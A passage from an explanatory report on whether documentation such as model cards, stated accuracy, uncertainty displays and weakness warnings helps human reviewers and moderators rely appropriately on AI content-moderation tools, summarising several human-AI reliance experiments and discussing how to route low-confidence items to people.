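Such a trial would need to be much larger than most of the experiments so far. If 50% of reviewers chose correctly with a sparse card and 65% with a full one, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if each person judged several tools. With six decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between each person's decisions, researchers would need about 57 people per group.

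Reviewers in a trial have less at stake than reviewers at work, so a field test would also be useful. Because full cards will take time to write, ROOST could release them in random order through its moderation software, Coop. This would avoid deliberately hiding known weaknesses from some customers, which would be hard to defend. With customers' consent, researchers could compare the thresholds and review rules of customers who have a tool's full card with those of customers still waiting for one, and check both against labelled samples of the customers' own traffic.

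## Do people rely on a tool more wisely when told where it fails?

None of the experiments with whole documents checked whether people made the right choice. Other researchers have come closer by studying smaller decisions. They show people a model's verdict on one item at a time, tell some of them something a model card might contain, and record when people follow the verdict. Many of these experiments use items with known answers, so the results can show whether the information helped. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed performance information as a way to help people use a model's recommendations better, but that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether it works, or for whom.

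### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose three moderators each judge the same 100 posts using a tool that is right about 80 of them.

| Moderator | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
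| Wary | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Trusting | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Discerning | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 90 |

The wary moderator mostly under-relies on the tool, while the trusting one mostly over-relies on it. If a sentence on a card made the wary moderator behave like the trusting one, the moderator would follow 96 verdicts instead of 68 but get no more posts right. Researchers who measure only how often people follow a tool can't distinguish that change from an improvement.

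Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures based on this design. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong. Good information should raise at least one of these without lowering the other.

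### A stated accuracy

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates wanted to see their date again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some people were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told that its accuracy on a large test set was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but people followed the model more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%.

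After 20 dates, a screen showed everyone their own score and the model's actual score so far, which was 80%. The stated figure still affected how often people switched to the model's answer, but less than before. It accounted for about 6% of the variation before the screen appeared and 1.4% afterwards.

Two further experiments varied the score on the screen. When people learned that the model had been right every time, they still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. When they learned that it had been right only 55% of the time, that difference disappeared, but a wider gap in stated accuracy, between 50% and 90%, still had an effect. Stated accuracy therefore still influences people after they learn of the model's errors, but less strongly.

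It isn't obvious that people should discount the stated figure so heavily. A model that gets 16 of 20 cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%, whereas the stated figures came from a test on 500 people. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a follow-up with the same task, also warns that people give too much weight to a short run of observed results. But a developer's test set may differ greatly from a buyer's traffic, so a buyer has good reason to prefer results from their own traffic if they have more than 20 cases.

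People can also change their minds too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly in an AI system's accuracy handed it more decisions. New evidence moved that belief in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any stated accuracy raised people's trust in the machine, even 50%, which is no better than chance. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed most of that effect. The finding may not be robust, because *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust. Still, a developer loses nothing by writing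 "64 of every 100 flags were correct" beside a precision of 64%.

A tool's mistakes can correct a false impression of it only if people find out they are mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the rates were 48% for the always-wrong model and 38% for the always-right one, and the model's track record had no significant effect.

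### Uncertainty and confidence

A card can report how uncertain a tool's results are, and many tools also return a confidence score with each verdict. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of showing a model's uncertainty in an experiment where 190 people estimated apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each person estimated a rent, saw the model's figure and then estimated again. Four of the five groups also saw a graph of the probability the model gave each possible rent. The graph was narrow for one group, wide for another and lopsided for a third. The fourth group's graph had two peaks, with the model's figure in the dip between them.

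People who saw a graph ended up an average of $49 closer to the model's figure than people who saw none. The narrow graph brought them closest, but even the wide and two-peaked graphs, which gave reason for doubt, increased agreement. McGrath and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the second estimates may have been better or worse. People with a strong background in machine learning reacted more sensibly, changing their estimates most when the graph was narrow, but only nine of them saw that graph, so this is weak evidence that expert reviewers would read uncertainty correctly.

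In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to moderation, in which a positive verdict accuses somebody. They gave 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and operations, along with verdicts from an invented lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People knew the detector's accuracy, and their judgments stayed closer to the verdicts of the more accurate one. But the more confident an accusation was, the further their judgments moved from it.

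The slider people used to answer could explain part of this. A verdict at the end of the scale can be adjusted in only one direction, so anyone who compromises between the detector's verdict and their own view will move furthest from the most confident verdicts. The slider can't be the whole explanation, because people's corrections did not get larger in the same way for confident verdicts that a statement was true.

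People's corrections made the better detector's results worse, lowering the AUC from 0.90 for the detector alone to 0.76. With the weaker detector, people reached an AUC of 0.57 and the detector alone 0.54, which is not a significant difference. If moderators are similarly reluctant to accuse, they may reject the flags most likely to be right.

The AI's confidence was more useful for deciding whether the AI or people should judge an item. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with human raters on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right about 87.7% of them and the majority of raters about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose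 0.62 because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with its confidence or its reasoning did worse than unaided raters. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI was right, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than before (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Sending the difficult sentences to people who had this help raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

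In a later round, after the raters had gained experience, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than when they worked alone. An operator that tests a moderation screen on new staff should test it again once they have had practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 items where a model had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper treats this imbalance as a sign of over-reliance, but it would not count under Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, because people did no worse with help than without it. Rates of over-reliance can be compared between studies only if the studies define it the same way.

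### Descriptions of where the model errs

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tests the closest match to a card's entry on weaknesses. The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some had a mock AI tool that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and some had the same tool with warnings about its weak spots.

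Each participant judged 30 items. The tool was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five items of one difficult type, and one of the five items of another. Warnings appeared only on the ten difficult items, and each warning gave the tool's accuracy on that type of item.

People who had the tool and the warnings scored about 14 points higher on reviews and 8 points higher on birds than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, which people could already label with about 90% accuracy. The warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with the tool alone. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

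The warning helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who used the tool without the warning did worse on these birds than people with no tool, and the warning removed that harm. It worked because people could tell the woodpeckers apart once they stopped deferring to the tool.

The warnings did not help with the difficult reviews. The tool was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, yet people who saw the warning did no better on these than the other groups. There were only two possible answers, so they could have been right 80% of the time by always reversing the tool's verdict. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the tool even when they knew it was probably wrong. This is one more reason for a card to pair each weakness with a remedy.

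Cabrera and colleagues also think much of the improvement came from isolating the tool's errors, which made people more willing to follow it elsewhere. People's ratings of their trust in the tool did not change, so a survey of trust would not have shown the effect.

A developer can describe only the weaknesses it has found. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes training people on selected examples before they start work. Each person writes rules for when to defer to the classifier, and an organisation can turn these into guidelines. People with different strengths may need different rules for the same tool, and a card written for every buyer can't reflect those differences.

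### Rules for when the tool may act

The closest case to a reviewer's work is an experiment on content moderation. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to decide in advance when a toxicity classifier should be allowed to act. The workers did this by choosing keywords. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of the worker's keywords and the classifier labelled it toxic.

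The workers saw no accuracy figures. They searched more than 20,000 comments for a word, read the matching comments beside the classifier's verdicts, and decided whether to trust the classifier on comments containing that word. A comparison group wrote keyword rules, which report every comment containing a chosen word. Many Reddit moderators write such rules with a tool called AutoModerator.

The classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments. On other Wikipedia comments, the workers' rules had higher precision than the classifier alone or ordinary keyword rules. One of the best keywords was "you", which would be useless as an ordinary rule but worked here because the classifier was good at telling attacks from harmless mentions. On Reddit comments, where the classifier did much worse, the workers' rules still beat the classifier alone but not ordinary keyword rules. If a tool performs badly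 enough on a particular service, it may not be worth using there, even if people choose carefully when to rely on it.

Some workers also saw a list of the words that most influenced the classifier. On Reddit, their rules had lower combined precision than ordinary keyword rules. Many of these workers had chosen a common swear word from the list, although Reddit users often swear without attacking anyone. They may have assumed that the classifier was reliable on the words that influenced it most. A card that explains how a tool works could mislead readers in the same way if it doesn't also document where the tool is accurate.

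The experiment measured precision and the number of comments reported, but not recall. Suppose a classifier reports 1,000 comments, 600 of them toxic, and a set of rules cuts this to 300 reports, 240 of them toxic. Precision rises from 60% to 80%, but 360 toxic comments that the classifier caught now go unreported. Lai and colleagues argue that volunteer moderators with little time care more about precision than recall. The researchers had once run a version of the classifier on a Reddit forum, and its moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

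### Which information improved decisions

| Information or rule | Effect on trust or following | Effect on the joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy (Yin and colleagues) | High figures increased following, less so after feedback | Not the focus, as the study measured trust |
| Graph of uncertainty (McGrath and colleagues) | Increased agreement, even when the graph was wide | Not measured |
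| Confidence beside each verdict (Loconte and colleagues) | People moved away from confident accusations | Worse than the better detector alone |
| Low-confidence items sent to people (Jain and colleagues) | Not applicable | Better than the AI or people alone |
| Warnings about weak spots (Cabrera and colleagues) | No change in reported trust | Better than people alone in two tasks of three, but not clearly better than the tool without warnings |
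| Keyword rules for when the tool may act (Lai and colleagues) | Not the main question | Higher precision than the tool alone; better than ordinary keyword rules only on familiar data |

Rules that divided the work between people and the tool produced the best results. Information about the tool as a whole mostly changed how much people followed its advice, whether or not that advice was right.

### From single items to a rule for millions

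Most of these participants judged one item at a time, with the information in front of them, whereas a reviewer reads a card once and sets a rule that a system applies to millions of items. This makes some of the card's information easier to use. People in the bird experiment had to resist the tool's verdict each time a woodpecker appeared, but a reviewer who reads that a tool is weak in Tamil can set a single rule that sends every Tamil message to moderators.

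The benefit of such a rule depends on who takes over:

gain in accuracy = share of items sent elsewhere × (fallback's accuracy on them − tool's accuracy on them)

In the fact-checking experiment, people took over 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the tool, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. A card can supply only the tool's accuracy, so the reviewer has to measure the moderators' accuracy on the same kind of item. If none of the moderators reads Tamil, the rule will achieve nothing.

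A reviewer's misplaced trust also does more damage than a study participant's, because it affects all the traffic the tool handles. A participant who over-relies on a tool gets a few items wrong, and a warier participant may make the opposite mistake.

Experience may not correct the mistake either. Participants in Yin and colleagues' study saw the model's true score after 20 items, but a reviewer does not. Unless someone labels a sample of unflagged items, the reviewer is much like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who never saw the right answers. A flattering figure on a card could therefore influence a reviewer for longer than such figures influenced people in these experiments. This is an inference, because most of the participants were crowd workers or students doing low-stakes tasks, and professional reviewers may be more sceptical.

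The findings apply more directly to the moderators who work under the reviewer's rule, because they judge single items. Jain and colleagues' results suggest showing them evidence, such as earlier messages in the conversation, without the tool's verdict or confidence. But in a queue that contains only flagged posts, moderators already know the verdict. An operator could hide it by mixing in randomly chosen unflagged posts. Moderators would then have to judge each post on its merits, and the operator could use their labels on the unflagged posts to estimate how many violations the tool misses.
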